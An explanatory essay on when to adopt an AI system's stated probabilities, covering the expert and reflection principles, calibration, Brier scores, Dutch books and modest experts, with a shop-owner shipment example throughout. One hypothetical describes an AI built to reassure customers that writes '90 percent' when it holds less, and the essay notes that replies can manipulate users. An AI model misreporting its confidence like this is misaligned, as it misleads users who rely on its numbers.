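# When to Adopt an AI's Probabilities: Expert Deference and Reflection Principles

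## What does it mean to defer to someone else's probability?

Expert deference is a topic in formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief with mathematical tools. It concerns what probability we should give an event when someone better informed has already given it one. Philosophers worked out answers for weather forecasters, physical chances and a person's own later opinions. The same answers are relevant to AI systems, which now give probabilities to anyone who asks.

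Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system how likely a shipment is to arrive by Friday, and it answers 70 percent. She could adopt that probability as her own, lower it because the system's past estimates have been too high, raise it because the driver has just phoned her, or ignore it. To choose sensibly, she needs to know what adopting it would commit her to.

### Credence and conditioning

The shop owner's confidence is a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Say that before she asked, her credence in arrival by Friday was 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a late shipment. She also has credences on a supposition: how likely is arrival if there is a strike at the port? The philosopher David Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, defined a conditional credence of this kind as a quotient:

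P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If she gives 0.3 to a strike and 0.06 to both a strike and an on-time arrival, then her credence in an on-time arrival given a strike is 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2. If she learns that there is a strike, and nothing else, her credence in an on-time arrival drops from 0.6 to 0.2. This is called *conditioning*, which means replacing each credence with the credence conditional on what one has learned. The "nothing else" matters because a chatbot's reply usually comes with reasons and caveats, and she has to condition on those as well.

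The number in the reply is news, like the strike. She has learned that the system wrote "70 percent", so her new credence in arrival should be her old credence in arrival conditional on the system writing that. The laws of probability alone do not require this conditional credence to be 0.7. If she thought the system was generating numbers at random, her credence would still be 0.6.

### The expert principle and its relatives

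To defer completely is to have conditional credences that line up with the other party's numbers. Write E(A) for the probability, whatever it is, that the expert gives to A. The *expert principle* is then:

P(A | E(A) = x) = x

If you defer to an expert about A, your credence in A, given that the expert's probability for A is x, should be x. For example, a shop owner who gives probability 0.2 to the system writing "70 percent" for a shipment's arrival must give 0.14, which is 70 percent of 0.2, to the system writing that and the shipment arriving. The idea goes back to Haim Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1986, reprinted 2016), on probabilities of probabilities. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) gives an everyday example. Given that his local forecaster's probability for rain is 60%, his own is 60% too, and likewise for every other number and every other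 claim about the weather. He points out that he is deferring both to her information, which includes everything he has and more, and to her judgment, the way she gets from information to opinion. An AI might deserve deference to its information but not its judgment, or the reverse.

The x in the formula stands for a particular number, and the principle concerns what you should think on the supposition that the expert's number is x. The principle is easy to misread as requiring your credence to equal the expert's number even when you don't know that number. Lewis makes the same point about chance. On the misreading, you would have to be 50% confident of heads whenever a coin is in fact fair, even if you had good reason to think it bent. Similarly, a shop owner who hasn't yet consulted the system makes no mistake by having a credence of 0.6 when the system would have given 0.9.

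Even when read correctly, the principle is very demanding because it covers every value of x. If Elga's forecaster became confident that it would snow, he would too. But if she became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone crazy. He thinks complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealized cases.

There is also an oddity in how the principle gets its authority. Wolfgang Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, observes that Gaifman defined an expert as someone for whom the equation holds, which turns "trust the experts" into a tautology. Nobody can dispute it, and it tells the shop owner nothing about her AI. All the substance lies in whether this system, on this question, is an expert for her in the defined sense. (It is if, for instance, the system started from her own credences and has since conditioned on more evidence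 than she has.)

The best-known relative of the expert principle puts your own future self in the expert's place. Bas van Fraassen introduced it in 1984 as the *reflection principle*. With P0 for your credences now and P1 for your credences later, it is:

P0(A | P1(A) = x) = x

Given that tomorrow you will be 25% confident of rain, you should be 25% confident of it now. Spohn traces a version of this idea without numbers to Robert Binkley in 1968 (if you now believe that you will believe something tomorrow, you should believe it already) and finds the probabilistic version nearly explicit in Bruno de Finetti's work of the 1930s. He also lists well-known exceptions, in which you shouldn't defer to your later opinion because you expect to forget things, to be tired or drugged, or to fall for a prejudice. In such cases, Spohn proposes that the later self defer to the earlier one. On his account,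 deference depends on which of the two positions is better, and you have to judge that yourself.

The third familiar case is objective chance. Lewis held that a reasonable person who is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads will be 50% confident of heads, and he called this the Principal Principle. Suppose the coin has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. If you are still certain that the chance is 50%, your credence should stay at 50%, because the record bears on the next toss only through what it indicates about the chance. Lewis called evidence of this sort admissible. But if a reliable witness tells you how the coin landed, you should not stay at 50%. Chance is therefore an unusually strong expert, because once you know the chance, nearly everything else you could know in advance is irrelevant to your credence. An AI's probability does not have this status by default,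 so the driver's phone call may still matter after the system has replied.

### What deference requires before the expert has spoken

The expert principle also constrains what you should think before you hear anything. Your credence in A has to be an average of your credences in A conditional on each number the expert might give, weighted by how likely you think each number is. If you defer, each of those conditional credences is simply the expert's number. So:

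P(A) = the sum, over all x, of P(E(A) = x) × x

If you defer to an expert, your credence today should equal the expected value of the expert's. Suppose the shop owner has not yet asked the system, but is sure it will write either 0.9 or 0.5, and thinks each equally likely. Her credence should already be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Since it is 0.6, she must raise it, revise her guess about what the system will write, or admit that she does not defer to it. Lewis does the same calculation for chance. Someone who gives 27% credence to a coin's chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35% and 51% to its being 80% should be 62% confident of heads.

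A person who defers can therefore expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction. This provides a test of deference, since anyone who thinks "the AI will probably tell me this is more likely than I believe" needs to explain how that is consistent with deferring to the AI.

Satisfying the averaging condition does not prove deference, though. A system might report 0.9 or 0.5 depending on a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with shipments. A shop owner whose own probability is 0.7 would satisfy the condition exactly, but she should stay at 0.7 whichever number the system reports.

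### Calibration and scoring

People usually start judging a source's probabilities by checking their *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events it gives probability x, a share x happen. For example, of all the shipments it gives a 70 percent chance of arriving, 70 percent arrive.

A system's probabilities can be calibrated and still be useless. Suppose 70 of 100 shipments arrive on time. One system gives each shipment a probability of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, but its owner learns nothing about any particular shipment beyond the overall rate. A second system gives 0.9 to 50 of the shipments, of which 45 arrive on time, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 25 do. It is also calibrated, but its owner can use its probabilities to tell the safer shipments from the riskier ones.

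The *Brier score* picks up the difference. For N forecasts it is the mean squared distance between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The system that always writes 0.7 is off by 0.3 on 70 shipments and by 0.7 on 30, for a score of 0.21. The system that writes 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.17. The two would have scored equally on a measure of calibration alone. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes expected calibration error, the most common calibration measure in AI research, for this reason. Expected calibration error averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it can give an uninformative forecaster a perfect score.

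The Brier score has a second virtue. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is p and she reports q. By her own lights her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report cannot change p(1 − p), but (q − p)² is zero if she reports her real credence and positive otherwise. With a credence of 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.9 and 0.30 from reporting certainty. A score is a *proper scoring rule* if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her real credence. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1, so she would expect to do better by exaggerating. A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about her score, and she may have other things to gain from her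 report.

### Which number is the AI's?

A language model's "probability" could refer to at least three things, whereas a human forecaster's has one obvious meaning, and we assume that the probability she states is close to it.

The plainest candidate for an AI's probability is the one it states, such as the "70 percent" in its reply. Another comes from the way the model produces text. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the model is answering a yes-or-no question, one can read off the probability it gave to "Yes". Researchers can also train a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers that pass between the model's layers, fitted to predict something of interest, such as whether the answer is right.

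*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) measures models' confidence in their forecasts in two ways. The researchers had models rate their predictions on a scale from 1 to 10, then separately averaged the probabilities the models had given to the tokens of their answers. These two measures may not be about the same thing. Token probabilities attach to strings of text, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) stresses, whereas a credence attaches to a claim. "It will arrive by Friday" and "Yes, before the weekend" may express the same prediction, yet they compete for token probability.

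The candidates differ when measured against each other. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the token probabilities of an answer accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. Ratings from two presentations of the same question correlated at 0.63, so the rest of the variation was not all noise.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the internal values are the underlying quantity and the other two are imperfect copies. A probe on the model's state just before it answered accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure. But the same internal state was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Results can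 be quite different for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, right or wrong, while probes on the same questions ranked right answers above wrong ones between 60% and 80% of the time. Published comparisons disagree about whether stated or token probabilities are better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

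So a user who asks whether to defer to "the AI's probability" is asking up to three questions, and the answers may differ. Most users see only the number in the reply.

The expert principle doesn't presuppose that the AI believes anything. It only requires E(A) to be a number that can differ from one way the world might be to another, so that a person can have a credence in "the number is 0.7" and can learn that it is true. The price in a betting market is such a number, and nobody thinks the market has beliefs. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* concludes that even if language models have credences, the current techniques for detecting them may be unreliable, but the expert principle doesn't depend on detecting them. Belief becomes relevant with questions about honesty, where one wants to compare what a source reports with what it thinks.

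### Matching and delegating

In practice, deference can mean either matching or delegating. *Matching* is setting one's own credence equal to the stated probability. *Delegating* is letting the AI's probabilities, combined with one's own goals, determine a decision.

Suppose the shop owner can place a backup order for $25. Without one, a late shipment costs her $100 in lost sales. Her expected loss without the backup is $100 times the probability of a late arrival, so the backup is worth buying whenever the probability of on-time arrival is below 0.75. If she relies on her own credence of 0.7, she buys it and pays $25. Suppose she instead defers to a system that she regards as an expert and that is equally likely to output 0.9 or 0.5. She skips the backup if the output is 0.9, with an expected loss of $10, and buys it for $25 if the output is 0.5. Her expected cost falls to $17.50, which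 she can calculate before seeing the output.

She could delegate this decision to the system without matching its probabilities. If she finds the system a little too extreme, she might move to 0.85 when it gives 0.9, and to 0.6 when it gives 0.5. Her credences would never equal the system's, but they would always fall on the same side of 0.75, so she would make the same choices as if she had adopted its probabilities. At other prices, the choices could differ. With a backup at $12, the cut-off is 0.88, so she would place the order at her own 0.85 but skip it at the system's 0.9. A person can even be willing to delegate every decision without being willing to match. This is possible under a weaker condition called Total Trust, which requires only that her estimate of any quantity be at least t given that the expert's estimate is at least t.

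She could also match the system's probability without delegating the decision to it. The choice about the backup also depends on how likely the second supplier is to let her down. She may accept the system's 70 percent for the shipment but give no weight to its opinion of the supplier.

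## When does matching follow from ordinary probability theory?

The laws of probability require the shop owner to match a system's probabilities if the system started from her own and has since learned more. They do not require her to match every system. Every assumption in the proof of this result can fail for a real AI.

### An example with four possibilities

Suppose the shop owner knows that her shipment is in one of four places, and thinks each equally likely. How confident she is that it will arrive by Friday depends on where it is:

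| Place | Credence that it is there | Credence in arrival if it is there | Credence that it is there and arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local depot | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Truck | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Port | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Factory | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to 0.6, her overall credence in arrival. A *partition* is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and each possibility is a *cell*.

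Suppose an AI starts with the same numbers and looks up the tracking record, which shows where the shipment is and nothing else relevant. It conditions on what it finds, so its probability for arrival becomes 0.9 if the shipment is at the depot or on the truck, 0.5 if it is at the port and 0.1 if it is at the factory.

The owner sees only the reply. If it is "90 percent", she can infer that the shipment is at the depot or on the truck, but not which. Beforehand, she gave probability 0.5 to the shipment being in one of those two places, and 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.45 to it being in one of them and arriving. So her new credence in arrival is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If the reply is "50 percent", her new credence is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5, and if the reply is "10 percent", it is 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.1. Her new credence matches the AI's probability in every case, even though she may not learn the AI's evidence.

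She might then ask about the risk of damage, and the answer might reveal that the shipment is on the truck. Her credence in arrival would still be 0.9. More probabilities from the same AI cannot stop her credence from matching the AI's, because the AI had already taken into account all the information they are based on.

### The general proof

Let P be the user's credences and B₁, B₂, … Bₙ the cells of a partition. The AI starts from P, learns which cell is true and conditions on it, so in cell Bᵢ its probability for A is P(A | Bᵢ). Choose any number x that the AI might arrive at, and collect all the cells in which P(A | Bᵢ) = x. The AI's probability for A is x exactly when one of the collected cells is true. So, summing over those cells only:

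P(E(A) = x) = the sum of P(Bᵢ)

P(A and E(A) = x) = the sum of P(A | Bᵢ) × P(Bᵢ) = x × the sum of P(Bᵢ)

We can factor out x because P(A | Bᵢ) is x in every collected cell. Dividing the second line by the first gives P(A | E(A) = x) = x, which is the expert principle. This holds regardless of how many cells there are or how likely each one is.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proves that you should obey the reflection principle for your own future self if you are certain that you will condition on what you learn and that you will learn only truths. The arithmetic is the same if you replace your future self with an AI.

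The division only works if the user gives positive probability to the AI's arriving at exactly x. If the AI could arrive at any number between 0 and 1, each exact number may have probability zero. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* explains that the usual solution is to use intervals. Given that the expert's probability lies in a certain interval, the user's should lie in it too. This also handles rounding. If "70 percent" means anything from 65 to 75 percent, the user's credence should be somewhere in that range, but not necessarily at exactly 70 percent.

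### Six conditions

The example satisfied six conditions, and changing any of them can break the match.

1. *The AI starts from probabilities that the user endorses, and updates them correctly.* Suppose the AI gives shipments at the port an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, and the owner still thinks it is 50 percent. When it writes "80 percent", she can infer that the shipment is at the port, so her credence should be 0.5.

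2. *The AI's evidence includes the user's.* Suppose the driver has phoned the owner to say that his truck has broken down. If the shipment is on the truck, her credence in arrival is now 0.4 instead of 0.9. The AI hasn't heard about the call. When it writes "90 percent", she should think the depot and the truck equally likely, and her credence should be 0.65, halfway between 0.9 and 0.4.

3. *The AI is certain what its own probabilities are.* An AI that knows which cell is true can work out its own probability from that. If it could be unsure what its evidence was, it could also be unsure of its own probability, and the proof would not go through.

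4. *The AI reports the number it holds.* Suppose the developers built the AI to reassure customers, and it writes "90 percent" when the shipment is at the port as well. The reply now leaves three places open, and her credence should be the average of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, or about 0.77.

5. *The report moves the user only as evidence, and does not alter the event.* An owner who reads "10 percent" and pays the factory for express delivery has made arrival more likely. A reply can also manipulate her, so that her later credence, like that of someone on a drug, no longer follows from her evidence.

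6. *Neither party has mathematical or logical truths left to work out.* The laws of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. If the owner asks whether some 40-digit number is prime, her credence should already be 0 or 1, and there is nothing left for the AI to teach her. Spohn likewise restricts his reflection principle to empirical matters, and calls the epistemology of the formal sciences "a very different topic".

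The user has to be certain that these conditions hold. It isn't enough for them to hold, because the proof is about her credences, and an AI could meet all six without her having any reason to think so. She also has to condition on the AI's reply when it comes.

Nobody is certain of all this about a real AI. But a user who is nearly certain should nearly match, and Briggs has a formula for how nearly. It concerns a person's later credences, but it works for an AI as well:

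P(A | E(A) = x) = x − D

D is the amount by which the user expects x to be too high, compared with what she would think if she had the AI's evidence. For the reassuring AI, a reply of "90 percent" is exactly right if the shipment is at the depot or on the truck, and 0.4 too high if it is at the port. The average excess is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13, and 0.9 − 0.13 gives the earlier figure of 0.77. The formula follows from the laws of probability alone, so it holds even when the six conditions do not. A user can also be required to match an AI that she doesn't think much of, because D is zero if she expects the AI to be too high as often as too low, and by as much. Briggs calls this something of a lucky coincidence, since the user matches only because she can't tell which way the AI will err.

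The questions that follow drop the six conditions one at a time, beginning with the AI's certainty about its own probabilities.

### The betting argument for reflection

Van Fraassen instead used a *Dutch book argument* to try to establish reflection without any such conditions. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose her money whatever happens.

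Suppose the shop owner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will be 90 percent confident of arrival tomorrow. Given that she will be, her credence today is only 0.7. This violates reflection, which requires 0.9. A bookmaker who knows these numbers can offer her three bets on a ticket worth $100 if the shipment arrives and nothing if it doesn't:

- Today he buys the ticket from her for $70, on the understanding that the sale is off if she turns out not to be 90 percent confident tomorrow. The price is fair by her present credence of 0.7.
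- Today he also offers her an even bet on her own state of mind. She wins $10 if she is 90 percent confident tomorrow and loses $10 if she isn't.
- Tomorrow, if she is 90 percent confident, he sells her the same ticket for $90, which will then seem fair to her.

| | 90% confident tomorrow, shipment arrives | 90% confident tomorrow, shipment does not arrive | Not 90% confident tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
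| Ticket sold for $70 | −$30 | +$70 | $0 |
| Bet on her own confidence | +$10 | +$10 | −$10 |
| Ticket bought for $90 | +$10 | −$90 | $0 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

She loses $10 in every case. The loss is the size of the ticket ($100), times the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 (0.2), times the probability that she will be 90 percent confident (0.5). If her conditional credence today were 0.9, she would sell and buy at the same price and avoid the loss.

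Philosophers disagree about what this proves. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016), some find reflection so implausible that they reject all betting arguments in which the bets come at different times. They must then also give up one of the main defences of conditioning, which is a very similar argument. Others accept the argument for conditioning and look for a flaw found only in the argument for reflection.

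David Christensen, who belongs to the first group, replied in 1991 that the bets reveal only a conflict between a person's present and future opinions, which is no worse than a conflict between two people. Suppose the shop has two owners, one 70 percent confident of arrival and the other 90 percent. The bookmaker can buy the ticket from the first for $70 and sell it to the second for $90, so the shop is certain to lose $20. The owners disagree, and perhaps they shouldn't both bet for the shop, but the loss doesn't make either of them irrational.

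Briggs thinks that Christensen goes too far. A person has to make plans and carry them out, so her earlier and later opinions should fit together better than those of two strangers. Briggs instead objects that the bets against someone who violates reflection reveal self-doubt, not incoherence. The bets that the owner makes today do not lose in every possible situation. If she became 90 percent confident, the shipment failed to arrive and she had made no bets on the second day, she would be $80 ahead. Her loss is certain only because her future self will buy the ticket back at a price that she now considers too high. By contrast, Briggs argues, the bets against a person who fails to condition lose in every possibility compatible with what she has learned. Doubting your future self may be perfectly reasonable, and in that case it is sensible to keep that self from betting.

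Briggs's reply seems right. The bookmaker can exploit the owner only if she will actually be 90 percent confident tomorrow. An AI's 90 percent confidence doesn't let him exploit her unless she adopts its number. So the betting argument can't show that she ought to match an AI. At most it shows that she shouldn't plan to match one that she doesn't already regard as an expert. If she thinks an answer of "90 percent" would justify only 70 percent confidence, she can avoid a sure loss by planning to move to 70 percent when she reads it.

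In 1983, a year before van Fraassen's paper on reflection, the statistician Michael Goldstein proposed a similar principle, that a person's credence now should equal the expected value of her later one. Spohn, who had proposed the same thing in 1978, calls it almost equivalent to reflection. He explains that the equivalence depends on applying the condition to claims about the probabilities themselves, and on everyone being certain of their own probabilities. If the condition is applied only to whether the shipment arrives, an owner at 0.7 can meet it without deferring, as with the system that picks 0.9 or 0.5 by a coin toss. Applying it also to the claim "the shipment arrives and the system's probability is 0.9" rules this case out. A system that knows its own probability gives this claim 0.9 if it is at 0.9 and 0 if it is at 0.5, so the average is 0.45. But the owner thinks the coin toss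 has nothing to do with the shipment, and so gives the claim 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

### Does conditioning entail reflection?

Van Fraassen (1995) tried to derive reflection from conditioning alone, without Dutch books. In *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, Weisberg (2007) found a gap in his argument between the opinions a person might in fact come to hold and the opinions she thinks she might come to hold. Reflection concerns the second. Suppose the shop owner always conditions perfectly, but wrongly suspects that a phone call tomorrow will make her overconfident. She still violates reflection today, because she doesn't trust a credence that she thinks she might have.

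Weisberg also shows that Reflection does follow if the person knows her own credences and is certain that she will go on knowing them, the things she might learn form a partition, and she is certain that she will condition on what she learns. Briggs proves it from slightly weaker assumptions. Both results require a good deal of self-knowledge, and philosophers are still working out what happens without it. Van Fraassen's *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023) responds to work by Rescorla that weakens both the assumption that people know their own credences and the idea of a sure loss.

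*Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) proves a result in the opposite direction. Even if no one has said what a person learned, we can represent her change of opinion as conditioning if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects her earlier credences with the possible later ones. So an AI need not literally store its owner's probabilities and condition on a tracking record. If its numbers stand in the right relation to her credences, she can treat its possible reports as the cells of a partition, and the proof applies as if the AI had conditioned her probabilities on such a record.

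### Are other experts like your future self?

Spohn accepts that reflection is formally a case of the expert principle, but he doesn't think a general principle about experts can replace it. He holds that every simple change in your own opinions is for the better or for the worse, judged by how close it brings you to the truth, so you can always say which of your earlier and later selves should defer to the other. But he observes that most other people are neither better nor worse informed than he is, because their opinions rest on different things. Neither the expert principle nor a rule for ignoring people who know less applies to them. An AI that has read the tracking record but hasn't heard from the driver is likewise neither better nor worse informed than the shop owner.

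The comparison would be easier if each body of evidence supported exactly one set of credences, a claim philosophers call *uniqueness*. Brian Hedden defends it, along with the view that you should treat your own opinions at other times exactly as you treat other people's. If uniqueness is true, a perfectly rational AI with all of the owner's evidence is automatically an expert for her, because only one starting point is reasonable. Spohn thinks the burden of proof is on the defenders of uniqueness, who would have to say what the one correct starting point is, and he doubts that they can. Without uniqueness, an AI could know everything the owner knows and more, reason flawlessly, and still not be an expert for her, because it may have a different starting point that is just as reasonable as hers. For example, it may start at 80 percent for shipments at the port while she starts at 50 percent.

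Matching is therefore a theorem that holds under certain conditions, rather than a separate duty to respect experts. An owner can reasonably decline to match an AI if she doubts one of the conditions, but if she accepts them all, she can't reject the conclusion just because it is unwelcome. Luc Bovens gives an example where it is unwelcome. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. It seems wrong for her to lose confidence before any contrary evidence has arrived. Briggs answers that she should lower her confidence now if she expects her later doubts to rest on true evidence that isn't misleading, and expects to respond to it correctly.

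## What if the AI doubts its own reliability?

An AI might tell the shop owner that her shipment has a 70 percent chance of arriving on time, and that there is a 20 percent chance the AI has misjudged the evidence. The proof that she should match an AI's probabilities required the AI to be certain of them. If the AI lacks that certainty, she can't match it on every question, but she may still be wise to let it make her decisions.

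### Why matching fails

Suppose the owner knows two freight forecasters, Bob and Carol, and wants to defer to whichever is better at reading shipping data. She calls that person the expert, but she doesn't know who it is. Bob gives probability 0.8 to being the expert himself and 0.2 to Carol being the expert.

On the supposition that Bob is the expert, the laws of probability require the owner to give "Bob is the expert" a probability of 1. But on that supposition the expert's probability for this claim is 0.8, so she can't also match the expert.

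Bob is a *modest* expert, meaning he isn't certain that his own probabilities are the ones to defer to. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues explain in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that the problem is general, because nobody can obey the expert principle on every question while leaving open that the expert is modest.

The failure can also affect ordinary questions. Say Bob would give a shipment a 0.9 chance of arriving if he were sure that he was the expert, and 0.5 if he were sure that Carol was. He gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so his actual probability that the shipment will arrive is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the owner learns that Bob is the expert, she can disregard his doubt about it, and 0.9 looks like a better credence for her than 0.82.

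### Modesty in an AI

Suppose an AI gives a shipment a 70 percent chance of arriving. The AI is modest if it also gives some probability to 70 percent being the wrong assessment of its evidence, perhaps because it may have misread the tracking record. Being unsure whether the shipment will arrive doesn't by itself make the AI modest, and it can be modest even if it knows that it wrote "70 percent".

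Whether an AI counts as modest depends on what the owner defers to. If she defers to the number the AI writes, and the AI knows what it writes, the AI isn't modest. If she defers to the probability its evidence supports, the AI may be modest, because it may be as unsure as Bob about what that probability is.

Philosophers often discuss this using a clock that has one hand and no marks. Suppose an AI reads such a clock from a blurry photo and can place the hand only to within a minute. If the hand is at 20, the evidence supports giving a probability of a third each to 19, 20 and 21. But the AI can't tell that the hand is at exactly 20, so it can't tell whether its evidence supports those probabilities or a set centred on 19 or 21. Now suppose you learn that the evidence supports a third each for 19, 20 and 21. You should then be certain that the hand is at 20, but matching those probabilities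 would have you give 20 only a third.

Timothy Williamson introduced the unmarked clock for another purpose, and David Christensen and Adam Elga used it to argue against the principle that one should match whatever probabilities one's evidence supports. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that their criticisms fail because ideal agents are subject only to random errors, not systematic ones. Even if that is right about ideal agents, it helps little with an actual AI, which may well make systematic errors.

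### Elga's repair and the anti-expert

Elga proposed a repair in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013). Write f for a complete set of probabilities that the expert might have, and E = f for the claim that f is the expert's set. The repaired principle, *New Reflection*, is:

P(A | E = f) = f(A | E = f)

If you suppose that f is the expert's set of probabilities, you should adopt what f would become if the expert learned this too. This solves the problem with Bob. If he learned that he was the expert, his probability that he is the expert would rise from 0.8 to 1 and his probability for the shipment would rise from 0.82 to 0.9, and the owner can adopt both. The idea is that her supposition contains information that Bob lacks, so she should adopt the opinion he would have if he knew it.

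Dorst and colleagues agree that deference requires New Reflection but deny that New Reflection is enough. New Reflection constrains only what the owner thinks of the expert's *informed* opinions, the ones the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. The owner can therefore satisfy New Reflection even if the expert's actual opinions are terrible.

Suppose the owner thinks that arrival and delay are equally likely. If the shipment is going to arrive, the AI gives arrival a probability of 0.1, and if it is going to be late, the AI gives delay a probability of 0.1. If the owner and the AI both learned that the AI had the first set of probabilities, both would become certain of arrival. If they learned that it had the second set, both would become certain of delay, so New Reflection holds. But if the owner let this AI bet a dollar on arrival or delay for her, it would lose the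 dollar every time. The AI is an *anti-expert*, a source whose high probability for a claim should lower her credence in it.

Too much modesty can produce an anti-expert. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines two colleagues, Sybil and Phan, who know that one of them is the more diligent reasoner. Each is 90 percent confident that the other is, so the one who is in fact more diligent gives the truth a probability of only 0.1. They agree about everything if they suppose that Sybil is the more diligent, and also if they suppose that Phan is, so they satisfy New Reflection. But anyone who followed the more diligent colleague's advice about which of them is more diligent would certainly be misled.

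If the owner knew that a source was an anti-expert, she could still benefit from it by doing the opposite of what it recommends, so a source can be informative even if it isn't fit to make her decisions.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between the two principles. It concerns estimates of quantities, such as the number of days until a shipment arrives or the profit from a deal. An estimate is the average of the values that the quantity might take, weighted by their probabilities. A probability is also an estimate, of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Total Trust* requires, for every quantity X and every number t:

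(your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

If the owner learns that the AI's probability for arrival is at least 0.7, for example, her own should be at least 0.7.

Dorst's *Evidence* explains why the words "at least" matter. Suppose Carol, unlike Bob, is certain that she is the expert. Then the expert's probability for "Carol is the expert" is 0.2 if the expert is Bob and 1 if it is Carol. If the owner learns that this probability is exactly 0.2, she can infer that the expert is Bob, and her credence that Carol is the expert falls to 0. But if she learns only that it is at least 0.2, she learns nothing new, because that is true either way. In general, learning the expert's exact probability for a claim can count against the claim, if the number is lower than she expected. Learning only that the probability is above some threshold can't, provided that the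 expert's probabilities tend to be higher for truths than for falsehoods.

An AI can satisfy Total Trust even though the owner can't match it:

| What happens | Owner's credence that it will | AI's probability for arrival if it does | AI's probability for delay if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment arrives | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shipment is late | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Matching fails because the AI's probability for arrival is 0.9 only if the shipment arrives. Given that the AI's probability is 0.9, the owner should be certain of arrival. But the AI isn't certain, because it gives some probability to being in the other row, where its evidence would support 0.2.

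To check Total Trust, take any quantity that equals x₁ if the shipment arrives and x₂ if it is late. The AI's estimate of it is e₁ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ in the first case and e₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ in the second.

- If e₁ and e₂ are both at least t, the owner learns nothing from being told that the AI's estimate is at least t. Her own estimate, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, equals 3/7 of e₁ plus 4/7 of e₂, so it is at least t as well.
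- If only e₁ is at least t, she learns that the shipment will arrive, so her estimate becomes x₁. Since e₁ is larger than e₂, x₁ must be larger than x₂. An average of the two can't exceed the larger one, so x₁ is at least e₁, and therefore at least t.
- If only e₂ is at least t, the same reasoning works with x₂.

Total Trust also implies the corresponding condition for "at most", but the two conditions together don't imply matching. Given that the AI's probability for arrival is at least 0.9, the owner's probability is 1. Given that it is at most 0.9, she has learned nothing and stays at 0.5. Both conditions hold, but given that the AI's probability is exactly 0.9, hers is 1, while matching would require 0.9.

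The example also violates the averaging condition that follows from the expert principle. The owner's credence in arrival is 0.5, but she expects the AI's to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. So someone who totally trusts a modest AI can consistently expect its credence to be higher, on average, than her own.

Total Trust may be useful even for objective chance. On some theories, the chances are modest because they depend on the whole pattern of events in history and give some probability to patterns that would have made the chances different. In *Bigger, Badder Bugs*, Levinstein and Spencer (2024) count principles of trust among the intermediate principles for connecting credence to chance.

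### Trusting and delegating

Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if you would be willing to let it make every decision for you, assuming it would choose by your goals. "Willing" means you expect its choice, whatever it turns out to be, to be at least as good as any option you could pick now.

In the earlier example, a backup order costs $25, and the owner loses $100 if the shipment is late and she has no backup. At her own credence of 0.5, she buys the backup for $25. The AI in the table would buy it only if the shipment was going to be late, so delegating has an expected cost of $12.50.

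Delegation requires Total Trust because, if the trust condition fails for some quantity, there is a choice that the owner shouldn't delegate. Suppose the anti-expert must choose between $60 in cash and a ticket that pays $100 if the shipment arrives. When its estimate of the ticket's value is at least $90, the owner knows that the ticket is worthless. The anti-expert takes the ticket when it is worthless and the cash when the ticket would have paid. The owner therefore expects $30 from delegating, but she could get $60 by taking the cash herself. For any failure of Total Trust, a similar choice can be constructed between the quantity itself and a fixed payment slightly below the threshold at which the condition fails.

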